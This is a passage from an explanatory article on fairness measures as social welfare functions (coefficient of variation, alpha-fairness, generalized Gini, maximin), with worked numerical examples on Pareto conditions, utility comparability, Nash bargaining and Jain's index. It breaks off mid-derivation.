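# Fairness measures as social welfare functions: the coefficient of variation, alpha-fairness, the generalized Gini function and maximin

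## Scoring an allocation: inequality measures and welfare functions

In economics, a social welfare function is a rule that takes a list of how well each member of a group fares and returns a single number, which is higher when the group as a whole is better off. People can use such a rule to compare ways of dividing something scarce, such as bandwidth among the users of a network, treatments among patients, or loans among applicants. The simplest rule adds up everyone's benefit, but the sum doesn't depend on who gets what, so a division with a very large total can leave somebody with almost nothing. Economists, philosophers and engineers have therefore proposed rules that also reward an even spread. Four that recur in optimization and machine learning are the coefficient of variation, alpha-fairness, the generalized Gini function and maximin.

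### The choice problem

Number the people from 1 to $n$, and write $u_i$ for how well person $i$ fares under some allocation, in whatever unit suits the case (profit, healthy years of life, megabits per second). The list $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ is the *utility vector*. Budgets, laws and physics limit what the decision maker can do, so only some utility vectors are within reach. The collection of those is the *feasible set*, $\mathcal{U}$. With a welfare function $W$ in hand, the task is to solve

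$$\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} W(u).$$

*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) illustrates this with a hospital that has a budget $B$. Treating patient $i$ costs $c_i$ and raises that patient's quality-adjusted life years from $a_i$ to $a_i + b_i$. Each group of patients whose total treatment cost is at most $B$ gives one utility vector, and the feasible set contains all of these vectors. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) uses the example of a bank that grants loans, where an applicant's utility can be the size of the loan times the predicted probability of repayment.

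Writing the problem this way commits the decision maker to welfarism, the position that only the utilities and the feasible set bear on the choice. Two allocations with the same utility vector get the same value of $W$, even if one breaks a promise and the other keeps it. A decision maker who cares about promises has to build them into the utilities or into the constraints that define the feasible set.

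### Why an inequality measure cannot be the whole objective

Suppose three people share a resource and only three allocations are feasible.

| Allocation | Utilities | Total | Gini index | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 5, 12) | 18 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| B | (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C | (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are *inequality measures*, which score only how unevenly utility is spread. The Gini index is the average gap in utility over all ordered pairs of people, divided by twice the mean. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both are zero when everyone has the same utility.

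A has the largest total, and C is the most equal. Persons 1, 2 and 3 get 4, 5 and 6 under B but only 3 each under C, so all three would choose B. A program that minimizes either inequality measure still picks C. If (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) were added to the feasible set, the program would score it the same as C, since both have zero inequality. This happens because dividing by the mean removes the total from the score, and no other term in the objective depends on the total.

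This happens outside toy examples too. The operator of a local electricity grid with many rooftop solar panels sometimes has to cap how much each household may generate to keep voltages within limits. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, compare two feasible outcomes for two households, (2, 1) and (1, 1). Minimizing the Gini index selects (1, 1), which takes a unit from one household without giving it to the other. They warn that variance and Jain's index (a fairness index from computer networking) can cause the same conflict, and can even lead to capping every household for no benefit.

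Chen and Hooker's guide reserves inequality measures for cases where equality itself is the main goal. They can also serve as one term of a larger objective, but on their own they don't measure the overall level of utility.

### What to ask of a welfare function

The move from C to B is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A *monotone* welfare function never gives a lower score after such a change. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes two stricter conditions: weak Pareto, under which the score must rise whenever everyone gains, and strong Pareto, under which it must rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Choosing (1, 1) over (2, 1) on the solar grid violates only strong Pareto, because the second household is equally well off either way. Choosing C over B violates both.

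The Pareto criterion often cannot rank two allocations. Going from B to A, person 1 loses 3 and person 3 gains 6, so neither allocation is a Pareto improvement on the other. Ranking them requires a further judgment.

One candidate is *symmetry* between persons, which means the score does not change when people swap places, so (1, 5, 12) and (12, 1, 5) score the same. Most writers treat symmetry as a minimum requirement of fairness. Matt and colleagues leave it optional because some grid regulations give certain generators priority over others, and a symmetric function cannot represent such priorities.

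The condition that deals with spread comes from the economist Hugh Dalton, who built on a remark by his colleague Arthur Pigou. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, argued that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the transfer does not more than reverse their positions. This is now the *Pigou-Dalton transfer*. Take A, and let person 3 give 3 units to person 1:

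$$(1, 5, 12) \to (4, 5, 9).$$

The total stays at 18 and the Gini index falls from 0.41 to 0.19. The gap between the two people was 11, so a transfer of 5.5 would make them equal and a transfer of 11 would swap their places. A transfer of 8 produces (9, 5, 4), the same list as before with the names swapped. Chen and Hooker's guide allows only transfers up to half the gap, but for a symmetric function the two definitions are equivalent. A welfare function satisfies the condition if no such transfer lowers its score. All four functions satisfy it, at least in this weak sense, and so does the plain sum, because a transfer leaves it unchanged.

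The condition also covers transfers that widen the gap between the worst-off person and the next person up. Suppose person 3 in allocation A gives the 3 units to person 2 instead, which yields (1, 8, 9). This is a valid Pigou-Dalton transfer, and the Gini index falls to 0.30. But person 1 still has 1, and the gap to the next person up has grown from 4 to 7, so it is debatable whether the new allocation is more equal. Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes thought the condition too strong for this kind of reason. According to Chen and Hooker's guide, they proposed a weaker one in 2005, which covers only transfers that take equal amounts from everyone above some point in the ranking and give equal amounts to everyone below some lower point. Their condition covers the gift to person 1 but not the gift to person 2, which skips the person at the bottom.

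A function is *Schur-concave* if, for any two vectors with the same total, it never gives the more evenly spread one a lower score. This property combines symmetry and the transfer condition. One vector is more evenly spread than another if, when both are sorted from lowest to highest, its running sums are nowhere lower than the other's. The running sums are 1, 6, 18 for (1, 5, 12) and 4, 9, 18 for (4, 5, 9), so (4, 5, 9) is more evenly spread. This ordering is called majorization. By a standard theorem, which *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses as its definition of equity, one vector is more evenly spread than another exactly when a finite series of Pigou-Dalton transfers and swaps of places turns the other vector into it.

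Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026), in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, explain Schur-concavity with two people. If Alice has no more than Bob, then taking from Alice to give to Bob cannot raise the score. They also note that every symmetric concave function is Schur-concave, which gives a convenient test.

Schur-concavity does not prevent the mistake of choosing C over B, since the negatives of the Gini index and the variance are both Schur-concave. The sum of squared utilities is monotone when utilities are positive, but maximizing it rewards inequality, because its value is 170 for (1, 5, 12) and 122 for (4, 5, 9). An objective meant to reflect both the total and the spread needs both properties, and neither implies the other, so it is worth checking each one.

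How much the choice of $W$ matters depends on the feasible set. Banerjee and colleagues study resources that must be fully distributed, each among a known set of eligible people, with utility equal to the amount received. When all the resources and eligible sets are known in advance, there is always a most evenly spread outcome. It maximizes every Schur-concave function, so it is optimal whichever one is used. The choice matters when the total changes with the split, as it does among A, B and C.

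### The Lorenz curve

Dalton recognized that his principle compares only distributions with the same total and the same number of people. No series of transfers turns A, with a total of 18, into B, with 15. The *Lorenz curve*, which Max Lorenz proposed in 1905, avoids this limit by using shares. To draw it, we order people from poorest to richest and plot, for each fraction of the population, the share of the total that the poorest fraction of that size holds. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal.

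| Allocation | Share of the poorest person | Share of the poorest two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6% | 33% |
| B | 27% | 60% |
| C | 33% | 67% |

C's curve lies above B's, which lies above A's. By the Lorenz criterion, a distribution with a higher curve is more equal. The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. For a small group, the curve is drawn by joining the plotted points with straight lines.

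Using shares assumes that doubling everyone's income does not change inequality. Schwartz and Winship adopt this assumption only tentatively in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*. Dalton rejected it and used a definition under which raising all incomes by the same proportion reduces inequality.

A bigger difficulty is that curves cross. Schwartz and Winship compared all 66 pairs of twelve countries using income data from around 1950. The curves crossed in 50 pairs, so the criterion could rank only the other 16. In one of the crossing pairs, India and the United States, the poorest fifth had 7.8% of income in India against 4.8% in the United States, but the poorest four-fifths had 44.5% in India against 54.3% in the United States. Whether India was more equal depends on which part of the distribution one cares about.

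When Lorenz curves cross, reasonable measures can also contradict each other. Take (2, 8, 8) and (3, 4, 11), which both add up to 18. The coefficient of variation ranks (2, 8, 8) as more equal, at 0.47 against 0.59 for (3, 4, 11). A measure that puts enough weight on the poorest person reverses the order, because that person has 2 in (2, 8, 8) and 3 in (3, 4, 11). The British economist Anthony Atkinson proved in 1970 that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, some pair of reasonable measures will rank the two distributions in opposite orders.

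### The equally distributed equivalent

Atkinson responded by making the value judgment explicit. Rolf Aaberge writes in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) that Atkinson thought any measure of inequality rests on some concept of social welfare, and that one should start with that concept. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper. Atkinson used the *equally distributed equivalent*, which is the utility $u_e$ that would score the same as the actual vector if everyone had it.

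$$W(u_e, \dots, u_e) = W(u_1, \dots, u_n)$$

Atkinson's algebra for incomes also applies to utilities. Let $W$ be the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. Allocation A then scores $\log 1 + \log 5 + \log 12 = \log 60$, and three people with a utility of $\sqrt[3]{60} \approx 3.91$ each would score the same. So $u_e$ is 3.91 for A, although A's mean utility is 6. It is 4.93 for B and 3 for C.

The gap between $u_e$ and the mean $\bar u$ yields an inequality measure, $I = 1 - u_e/\bar u$. It is the fraction of the total that one could give up, without lowering the score, in return for a perfectly equal split of the rest. For A that is about 35%, and for B a little over 1%. Rearranging gives

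$$u_e = \bar u \,(1 - I),$$

which Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, calls an abbreviated welfare function. Here is a way of putting the total back: inequality enters as a discount on the mean, so C's perfect equality no longer makes up for its low mean. Creedy adds that the Gini index fits the same formula, with a $W$ that weights incomes by their rank.

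Fifty years earlier, Dalton had tried a similar measure, dividing the welfare that an equal split would produce by the welfare actually attained. For A with logarithmic welfare, this ratio is 1.31. Adding 1 to each person's welfare lowers the ratio to 1.18, although the ranking of allocations stays the same. The equally distributed equivalent is 3.91 in both cases.

Another advantage is that it is in the same unit as the utilities. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, require this of any fairness measure they allow: if everyone has $c$, the score must be $c$. They add the score to the revenue of a platform such as a taxi company, so the two have to be on a comparable scale.

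Under the sum, $u_e$ is the mean, which is 6 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. Under the sum of logarithms, the values are 3.91, 4.93 and 3, and if only the lowest utility counts, they are 1, 4 and 3. B scores higher than C each time, as it must under any monotone function. The three functions differ only in where they rank A, which comes first under the sum, second under the sum of logarithms and last when only the lowest utility counts.

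### Four candidates

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the utilities divided by their mean, and as an inequality measure it is something to minimize: $CV(u) = \frac{1}{\bar u}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}$.
- Alpha-fairness transforms each utility and then adds, with a larger $\alpha \geq 0$ giving more priority to people who have little: $W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$, or $\sum_i \log u_i$ when $\alpha = 1$.
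- The generalized Gini function sorts the utilities so that $u_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq u_{(n)}$ and takes a weighted sum with the largest weight on the lowest: $W(u) = \sum_k w_k u_{(k)}$, where $w_1 \geq \dots \geq w_n \geq 0$.
- Maximin takes the lowest utility as the score of the whole vector: $W(u) = \min_i u_i$.

The four measures come from different fields. Maximin goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls's 1971 theory of justice. Tu and colleagues credit the generalized Gini function to the economist John Weymark, who published it in 1981. Chen and Hooker attribute alpha-fairness to Mo and Walrand, who proposed it in 2000 for sharing capacity in communication networks, though Atkinson had used the same power function for incomes thirty years earlier. The coefficient of variation is an ordinary statistic that Dalton tested in 1920 under the name relative standard deviation. Network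 engineers used it too. Jain, Chiu and Hawe, in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, mention that Wong and Lam had defined the fairness of a network by the squared coefficient of variation of its delays.

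## Deciding whose utility counts and in what units

All four functions take a list of numbers as input. Whoever makes the list has to decide who gets an entry, what the entry measures, and whether a 5 for one person means the same as a 5 for another. These choices can change the outcome as much as the choice of function does.

### What one entry stands for

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a school with money to help some students pass an exit exam. The school trains a model to predict which students the aid will work for and admits students on that basis. A student's entry in the utility vector could be a place in the program, the probability of passing, or the student's benefit from passing. The model only predicts whether aid will work, so the school ignores how much each student gains from passing. Rosenfeld and Xu also interpret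 ordinary accuracy as a welfare function, the average of entries that are 1 for people the model classifies correctly and 0 for everyone else. Anyone who trains a classifier on people has therefore chosen a utility vector, perhaps without meaning to.

Resources are easier to observe than benefits. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, mention the argument that, when the only question is how to divide income, consumption is the only measure of utility backed by hard evidence. The economist Amartya Sen objected to comparing resources because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A person with a disability, for example, may need more of a good to get the same use from it. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning the range of things a person is able to do or be.

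Anyone who measures benefit should check how much aversion to inequality the measure already includes. Suppose a person with income $r$ has utility $\sqrt{r}$, so that each extra dollar adds less than the last. Summing these utilities is equivalent to applying alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 0.5$ to incomes. Applying $\alpha = 0.5$ to the utilities as well gives a sum of $r^{0.25}$, which is $\alpha = 0.75$ on incomes. An analyst who treats 0.5 as the whole correction for inequality has therefore counted aversion to inequality twice.

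Another choice is whether to measure a person's total utility or their gain over what they would have had anyway. The hospital from the previous section has two patients and money to treat one. Patient 1 would have 2 quality-adjusted life years without treatment and 5 with it, and patient 2 would have 10 without it and 16 with it.

| Entry | Treat patient 1 | Treat patient 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
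| Total life years | (5, 10) | (2, 16) |
| Gain from treatment | (3, 0) | (0, 6) |

When utility is a patient's total years, maximin and the product of utilities both favor patient 1 (5 against 2, and 50 against 32). When utility is the years gained, the lowest utility and the product are zero whichever patient is chosen, so both functions give a tie. The sum favors patient 2 by 3 years in both rows, because each patient's starting point cancels out when the two options are compared.

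The period over which utility is measured also matters. Suppose two people can alternate between (10, 2) one year and (2, 10) the next, or take (5, 5) in both years. Maximin applied to each year separately selects (5, 5). Over the two years, alternating gives each person 12 and the even split gives each 10, so applying maximin year by year leaves both worse off.

Entries can also stand for groups. Suppose a city of 900 people has a utility of 6 per person and a village of 100 has 8 per person. The group totals are 5,400 and 800, so maximin on totals gives priority to the village, even though its residents are better off. Averages avoid that mistake, but they hide the spread within each group and give the village the same weight as a city nine times its size.

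### What each function has to compare

Utility often has no agreed unit or zero. Economists therefore list the changes to the utility numbers that should make no difference, and require a rule to rank options the same way before and after them. They call this requirement *invariance*. The less we can compare utility between people, the more changes must leave the ranking the same, and the fewer rules meet the requirement.

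In the table, $a$ and $b$ are constants that everyone shares, $a_i$ and $b_i$ can differ from person to person, and every $b$ is positive. The last column covers only rules that treat people symmetrically. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the next-lowest utility.

| What one can compare | Changes that must not matter | Rules that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's own gains only | $u_i \to a_i + b_i u_i$ | None that also respects weak Pareto |
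| Levels across people | $u_i \to \phi(u_i)$, one increasing $\phi$ for all | Maximin, leximin |
| Gains across people | $u_i \to a_i + b u_i$ | Sum |
| Levels and gains across people | $u_i \to a + b u_i$ | Sum, maximin, leximin, generalized Gini |
| Ratios across people | $u_i \to b u_i$ | All of these, alpha-fairness, coefficient of variation |
| Each person's own ratios | $u_i \to b_i u_i$ | Product (alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 1$) |

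The top row goes back to Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule exists if all we know is how each person ranks the options. Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if the numbers cannot be compared across people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains why. A rule that compares two options uses two numbers per person, and a suitable $a_i$ and $b_i$ turn those into any other two numbers in the same order, so the rule can depend only on the direction of each person's preference. If the rule must also satisfy weak Pareto and continuity, it has to follow one fixed person's utility and ignore everyone else's.

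If gains are comparable across people but levels are not, the sum is the only symmetric rule that satisfies weak Pareto, as d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977. Their proof uses an argument by John Milnor, which we can apply to the transfer from (1, 5, 12) to (4, 5, 9). We subtract each person's smaller utility (1, 5 and 9) from both vectors. This cannot change the ranking, because each person's zero is arbitrary. The results are (0, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 0), which a symmetric rule must score equally. Repeated sorting and subtracting shows the same for any two vectors with equal totals. So a symmetric rule cannot favor Pigou-Dalton transfers unless we can say who is better off than whom.

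If only utility levels are comparable, a sum of utilities has no meaning. Taking the logarithm of everyone's utility preserves the order of all levels but can reverse the ranking by sum. For A = (1, 5, 12) and B = (4, 5, 6), the sums are 18 and 15 before the change, and 4.09 and 4.79 after it. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results for this case, including Roberts's own from 1980. A continuous symmetric rule that satisfies weak Pareto must score an option by the utility at one fixed position when people are ranked by utility, such as the lowest or the highest. Adding a condition that gives worse-off people at least as much weight as better-off people selects the lowest position, which is maximin.

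The generalized Gini function needs both kinds of comparison, since it sorts people by level and then trades one person's gains against another's. Roberts points out that under every rule in this row, if (8, 14) is as good as (10, 10), then so are (9, 12) and (6, 18), which halve and double the gaps from 10. With weights (2/3, 1/3), all of them score 10, and so does (2, 26). A rule of this kind that accepts a mild inequality must therefore also accept a severe one with the same gaps scaled up. The product of the two utilities is 100 for (10, 10), 112 for (8, 14) and 52 for (2, 26), so it accepts the mild inequality and rejects the severe one. It can do so only because utility has a meaningful zero and 2 is close to it.

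Alpha-fairness with any $\alpha > 0$ and the coefficient of variation both depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 10 to everyone's utility changes A from (1, 5, 12) to (11, 15, 22) and B from (4, 5, 6) to (14, 15, 16). The coefficient of variation of A falls from 0.76 to 0.28. The product of utilities, which alpha-fairness maximizes at $\alpha = 1$, rises from 60 to 3,630 for A and from 120 to 3,360 for B, so the preferred allocation changes from B to A. Megabits, incomes and life years have a natural zero, but a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 doesn't, so relabeling it 0 to 4 can change which allocation is preferred.

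Proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of utilities, still works when each person has a separate unit, because changing person $i$'s unit multiplies every option's product by the same $b_i$. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the converse by taking logarithms. Multiplying by $b_i$ becomes adding $\log b_i$, so separate units become separate zeros, and the result for the sum applies to the logarithms. They add that everyone's zero still has to stand for something similar, such as the worst possible outcome, so one comparison between people remains. All utilities also have to lie on the same side of zero. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found that continuity, weak Pareto and separate units lead to a weighted product if utilities are positive, but to a dictatorship if they can take any sign. Proportional fairness is therefore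 a poor fit for profits that may turn into losses.

Measuring different groups' utilities on different scales causes a similar problem. According to *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales*, if subgroups have independent scales, a single subgroup's utilities determine the whole ranking. A hospital that scores patients in life years and staff on a survey should therefore find a common scale before combining the scores.

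### One unit shared between two users

Split one hour of tutoring between two users. User 1 gets a share $x$ and gains $x$ marks on a test, and user 2 gets the rest and gains $k(1-x)$ marks on a different test. At the alpha-fair optimum, moving a little time from one user to the other changes nothing, so

$$x^{-\alpha} = k\,\bigl(k(1-x)\bigr)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{1-x}{x} = k^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

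If both users learn equally fast, but user 2's test is marked out of 100 and user 1's out of 10, then $k = 10$. If the two tests had the same maximum, $k$ would be 1, and if the maximums were swapped, $k$ would be 0.1 (up to a common factor, which affects none of these functions). The table gives user 1's share of the hour.

| Objective | $k = 10$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
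| Sum | 0 | any split | 1 |
| Generalized Gini, weights (2/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Maximin | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Minimizing the coefficient of variation gives the same shares as maximin, since both equalize the marks. The shares stay the same under the change of scale only when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, a finer scale for user 2's marks makes user 2 look more productive, so user 2 gets more time. When $\alpha$ is above 1, it makes user 1 look needier, so user 1 gets more time.

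Under the generalized Gini function, a small change in $k$ can change the allocation abruptly. The function equalizes the marks if the weight on the lower utility is more than $k$ times the weight on the higher one, and otherwise it gives user 2 the whole hour. Here the ratio of the weights is 2, so user 1 gets 66% of the hour at $k = 1.9$ and nothing at $k = 2.1$.

The trade-off between total learning and an even spread in the $k = 10$ column is real if user 2 learns ten times as fast, but it is an artifact of the scoring if the tests merely have different maximums. The formula is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know where $k$ comes from. Using tutoring time as the utility amounts to setting $k = 1$. So does relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best and then adds up the results. d'Aspremont and Gevers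 report Arrow's criticism that, under this method, adding an option everybody considers worst can change which of the other options wins.

People may also disagree about $k$. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) studies how to merge conflicting comparisons into one. If the comparisons are ratios, a weighted geometric mean works, so two equally weighted judges who put $k$ at 5 and 20 would settle on 10. If the judges can compare only levels and gains, mild conditions force the group to adopt one judge's view.

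### Nash's axiom and the fallback point

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied two parties who can both gain by cooperating. If they fail to agree, each is left with a fallback utility $d_i$. His solution maximizes

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

which is proportional fairness applied to gains over the fallback. One of his axioms is that the agreement must stay the same if we replace $u_i$ with $a_i + b_i u_i$, with separate constants for each party. The usual reason is that utilities inferred from choices between gambles have no natural unit or zero. Subtracting the fallback removes $a_i$, and $b_i$ only multiplies the whole product. Sen's impossibility doesn't apply because the fallback supplies a third number per person, and ratios of a person's own gains survive the change.

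Chen and Hooker (2020) object in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that this axiom arguably rules out the comparisons we need to assess fairness. If it makes no difference whether user 2's marks are worth a lot or a little, we can't say that user 2 is worse off. They also object to the fallback, since an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair agreement. In the tutoring example with $k = 10$, user 1's share falls from 0.50 to 0.20 if, without an agreement, user 2 would gain 6 marks and user 1 none. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* repeats Sen's example of workers who accept terrible wages because their alternative is starvation.

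The same essay disputes the claim that Nash's solution avoids comparing people. The solution does compare them, though not by need, because it equalizes each party's marginal utility as a fraction of that party's total gain. It also gives less to a risk-averse party. If two users divide a resource and their utilities are $x$ for user 1 and $\sqrt{1-x}$ for user 2, who is risk-averse, user 1 gets two-thirds of it. The essay finds no obvious reason why fairness should favor the party who minds risk less.

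In his reply, *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti agrees that some of Nash's axioms are not convincing as principles of fair arbitration, and replaces the most disputed one, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He assumes that there is a true way to compare the two parties' utilities but that the arbitrator can't discover it. The arbitrator should at least avoid any outcome that is *Suppes-Sen dominated*, meaning that another feasible outcome, or that outcome with the two parties' utilities swapped, is a Pareto improvement on it. Mariotti proves that Nash's solution is the only one that is never dominated in this sense and doesn't change when each party's utility is rescaled separately.

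Suppose an arbitrator who doesn't know $k$ gives user 1 a share of 0.8. If $k$ is really 2, the utilities are (0.8, 0.4). An even split would have given (0.5, 1.0), which dominates because both the higher and the lower utility are larger. Only the even split is undominated for every possible $k$. It maximizes the product of the utilities, and a dominating outcome would need a larger product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, is also unaffected by units, but Mariotti constructs a case in which it is dominated.

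The reply supports proportional fairness when nothing is known about how the units compare. An arbitrator who knows that $k$ is 10 can give user 1 a share of 0.91, which leaves both users with 0.91 marks. This split is also undominated, so the choice between the two depends on how much weight the worse-off user should get. Mariotti also measures utilities from the fallback, so his result does not resolve the complaint about unfair starting points.

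## Turning the coefficient of variation into an objective

The coefficient of variation (CV) is $\sigma/\bar u$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the utilities and $\bar u$ is their mean. For allocation A, (1, 5, 12), the mean is 6 and the squared deviations are 25, 1 and 36. Their average is 20.7, so $\sigma$ is 4.55 and the CV is 0.76. Statistical software often divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which would give 0.93, so it matters which version a published threshold uses.

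### Jain's index and generalized entropy

In 1984 Rajendra Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe of Digital Equipment Corporation were looking for a fairness score for shared computer systems. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* rejects several older measures. Variance depends on the unit: it is 4 (dividing by $n-1$) for users who get 1, 3 and 5 dollars, and 40,000 if we count in pennies. The ratio of the lowest allocation to the highest stays at 1/5 when the middle user goes from 3 to 4. The CV has neither fault, but it has no upper limit, and it is hard to say how unfair a CV of 359 is. Their replacement was

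$$J(u) = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i u_i^2} = \frac{\bar u^2}{\bar u^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1 + CV^2}.$$

The middle step holds because the average of the squares is $\bar u^2 + \sigma^2$. The index is 1 when everyone has the same amount and $1/n$ when one person has everything. If $k$ out of $n$ people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it equals $k/n$. Giving 2 dollars each to 10 people out of 100 therefore results in an index of 0.10 and a CV of 3. Jain's index also belongs to a family of fairness measures that follows from a short list of axioms.

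Economists know the same quantity in another form. The generalized entropy indices are a family of inequality measures that split exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. The member of order 2 is

$$GE_2(u) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{u_i}{\bar u}\right)^2 - 1\right] = \frac{CV^2}{2}.$$

| Allocation | CV | Jain's index | Generalized entropy, order 2 |
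| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = (1, 5, 12) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| B = (4, 5, 6) | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| C = (3, 3, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three measures always rank vectors the same way, so they are interchangeable until we combine them with the mean. Subtracting $CV$ from the mean gives a different trade-off than subtracting $CV^2$. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, warn of this for inequality measures in general.

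### Gaps among the rich count as much as gaps among the poor

If we take an amount $d$ from person $k$ and give it to a worse-off person $j$, the variance falls by

$$\frac{2d}{n}\,(u_k - u_j - d).$$

This formula depends only on the size of the transfer and the gap between the two people, not on how well off they are.

If four people have utilities (10, 20, 110, 120), moving 5 units from the second-poorest to the poorest gives (15, 15, 110, 120), and moving 5 units from the richest to the second-richest gives (10, 20, 115, 115). Either transfer lowers the CV from 0.773 to 0.771. The product of utilities rises by 12.5% after the first transfer but by only 0.2% after the second.

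Many economists think an inequality measure should respond more to transfers lower in the distribution, a property called *transfer sensitivity*. Shorrocks and Foster (1987), in *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures*, define it using a pair of simultaneous transfers, one that widens a gap and one that narrows a gap at a lower level. When (10, 20, 115, 115) becomes (15, 15, 110, 120), for example, a transfer-sensitive measure falls, but the CV doesn't change.

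The strength of this objection depends on what the entries measure. It is strong for raw incomes, since 5 dollars mean more to someone who has 10 than to someone who has 110. It is much weaker if the analyst has already converted income into a benefit with diminishing returns, because a gap of 10 then arguably means the same at every level. Squaring also makes large gaps dominate the measure. Chen and Hooker suggest the CV for cases where large deviations from the mean matter disproportionately.

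### What happens when the CV is the only objective

A program that minimizes the CV accepts any equal vector, however poor, and it can also throw utility away when the result is still unequal. Jain and colleagues define a *fair allocation mark*,

$$u_f = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\sum_i u_i},$$

and prove that a small gain to one person raises Jain's index if that person is below the mark and lowers it if they are above. For A the mark is 170/18, or 9.4, so any further gain to person 3, who has 12, counts as a loss. With persons 1 and 2 fixed at 1 and 5, the index peaks when person 3 has

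$$\frac{1^2 + 5^2}{1 + 5} = 4.33.$$

An optimizer that can discard utility will therefore cut person 3 from 12 to 4.33. This lowers the CV from 0.76 to 0.51 without benefiting anyone else. Jain and colleagues intended this behavior in a measure of fairness, since other users may resent a gain for someone who is already favored, but in an objective it reduces total utility by 43%.

*How to measure efficiency?* (2007) shows that no choice of constraints avoids the problem in general. Suppose an index gives $v$ a lower score than $u$, although $v$ is a Pareto improvement on $u$. If $u$ and $v$ are the only feasible options, optimizing the index selects $u$. An index must therefore be monotone if its optimum is to be Pareto-optimal for every feasible set, and the paper notes that Jain's index is not monotone.

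Minimizing the CV cannot select a Pareto-dominated vector when the total is fixed, because then no feasible vector is a Pareto improvement on another. Xie and Weber (2016) point out in *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* that maximizing Jain's index for a given total is equivalent to minimizing the sum of squares. When the total can vary, the objective has to include it. Three ways to do this are to maximize the mean minus the standard deviation, the mean times Jain's index, or the total subject to a cap on the CV.

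### Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean

The penalty form is

$$W(u) = \bar u - \lambda\sigma = \bar u\,(1 - \lambda\, CV),$$

where $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight on inequality. This is the abbreviated welfare function $\bar u(1 - I)$ with $I = \lambda\,CV$. The score is in the same unit as the utilities, and when everyone has $c$ the score is $c$. Subtracting the variance instead would mix different units, since a change from dollars to pennies multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000. Subtracting $\lambda\,CV$ from the mean has a similar defect, because it combines utility with a pure number. Chen and Hooker make this complaint about adding the Gini index to total utility, where they see no way to attach a meaning to the chosen weight.

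Among A, B and C, the penalty form selects A when $\lambda$ is below 0.27 and B when $\lambda$ is between 0.27 and 2.45. Above 2.45 it selects C, although everyone prefers B. With more people, the penalty form can select an option that everyone likes less than another at a much smaller $\lambda$.

To see when, differentiate the score with respect to one person's utility:

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \lambda z_i\right), \qquad z_i = \frac{u_i - \bar u}{\sigma}.$$

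Here $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which person $i$ is above the mean. The score falls when person $i$ gains if $\lambda z_i > 1$, so we need the largest value that $z_i$ can take. Let $d = u_i - \bar u$. The other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $-d$, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal, so

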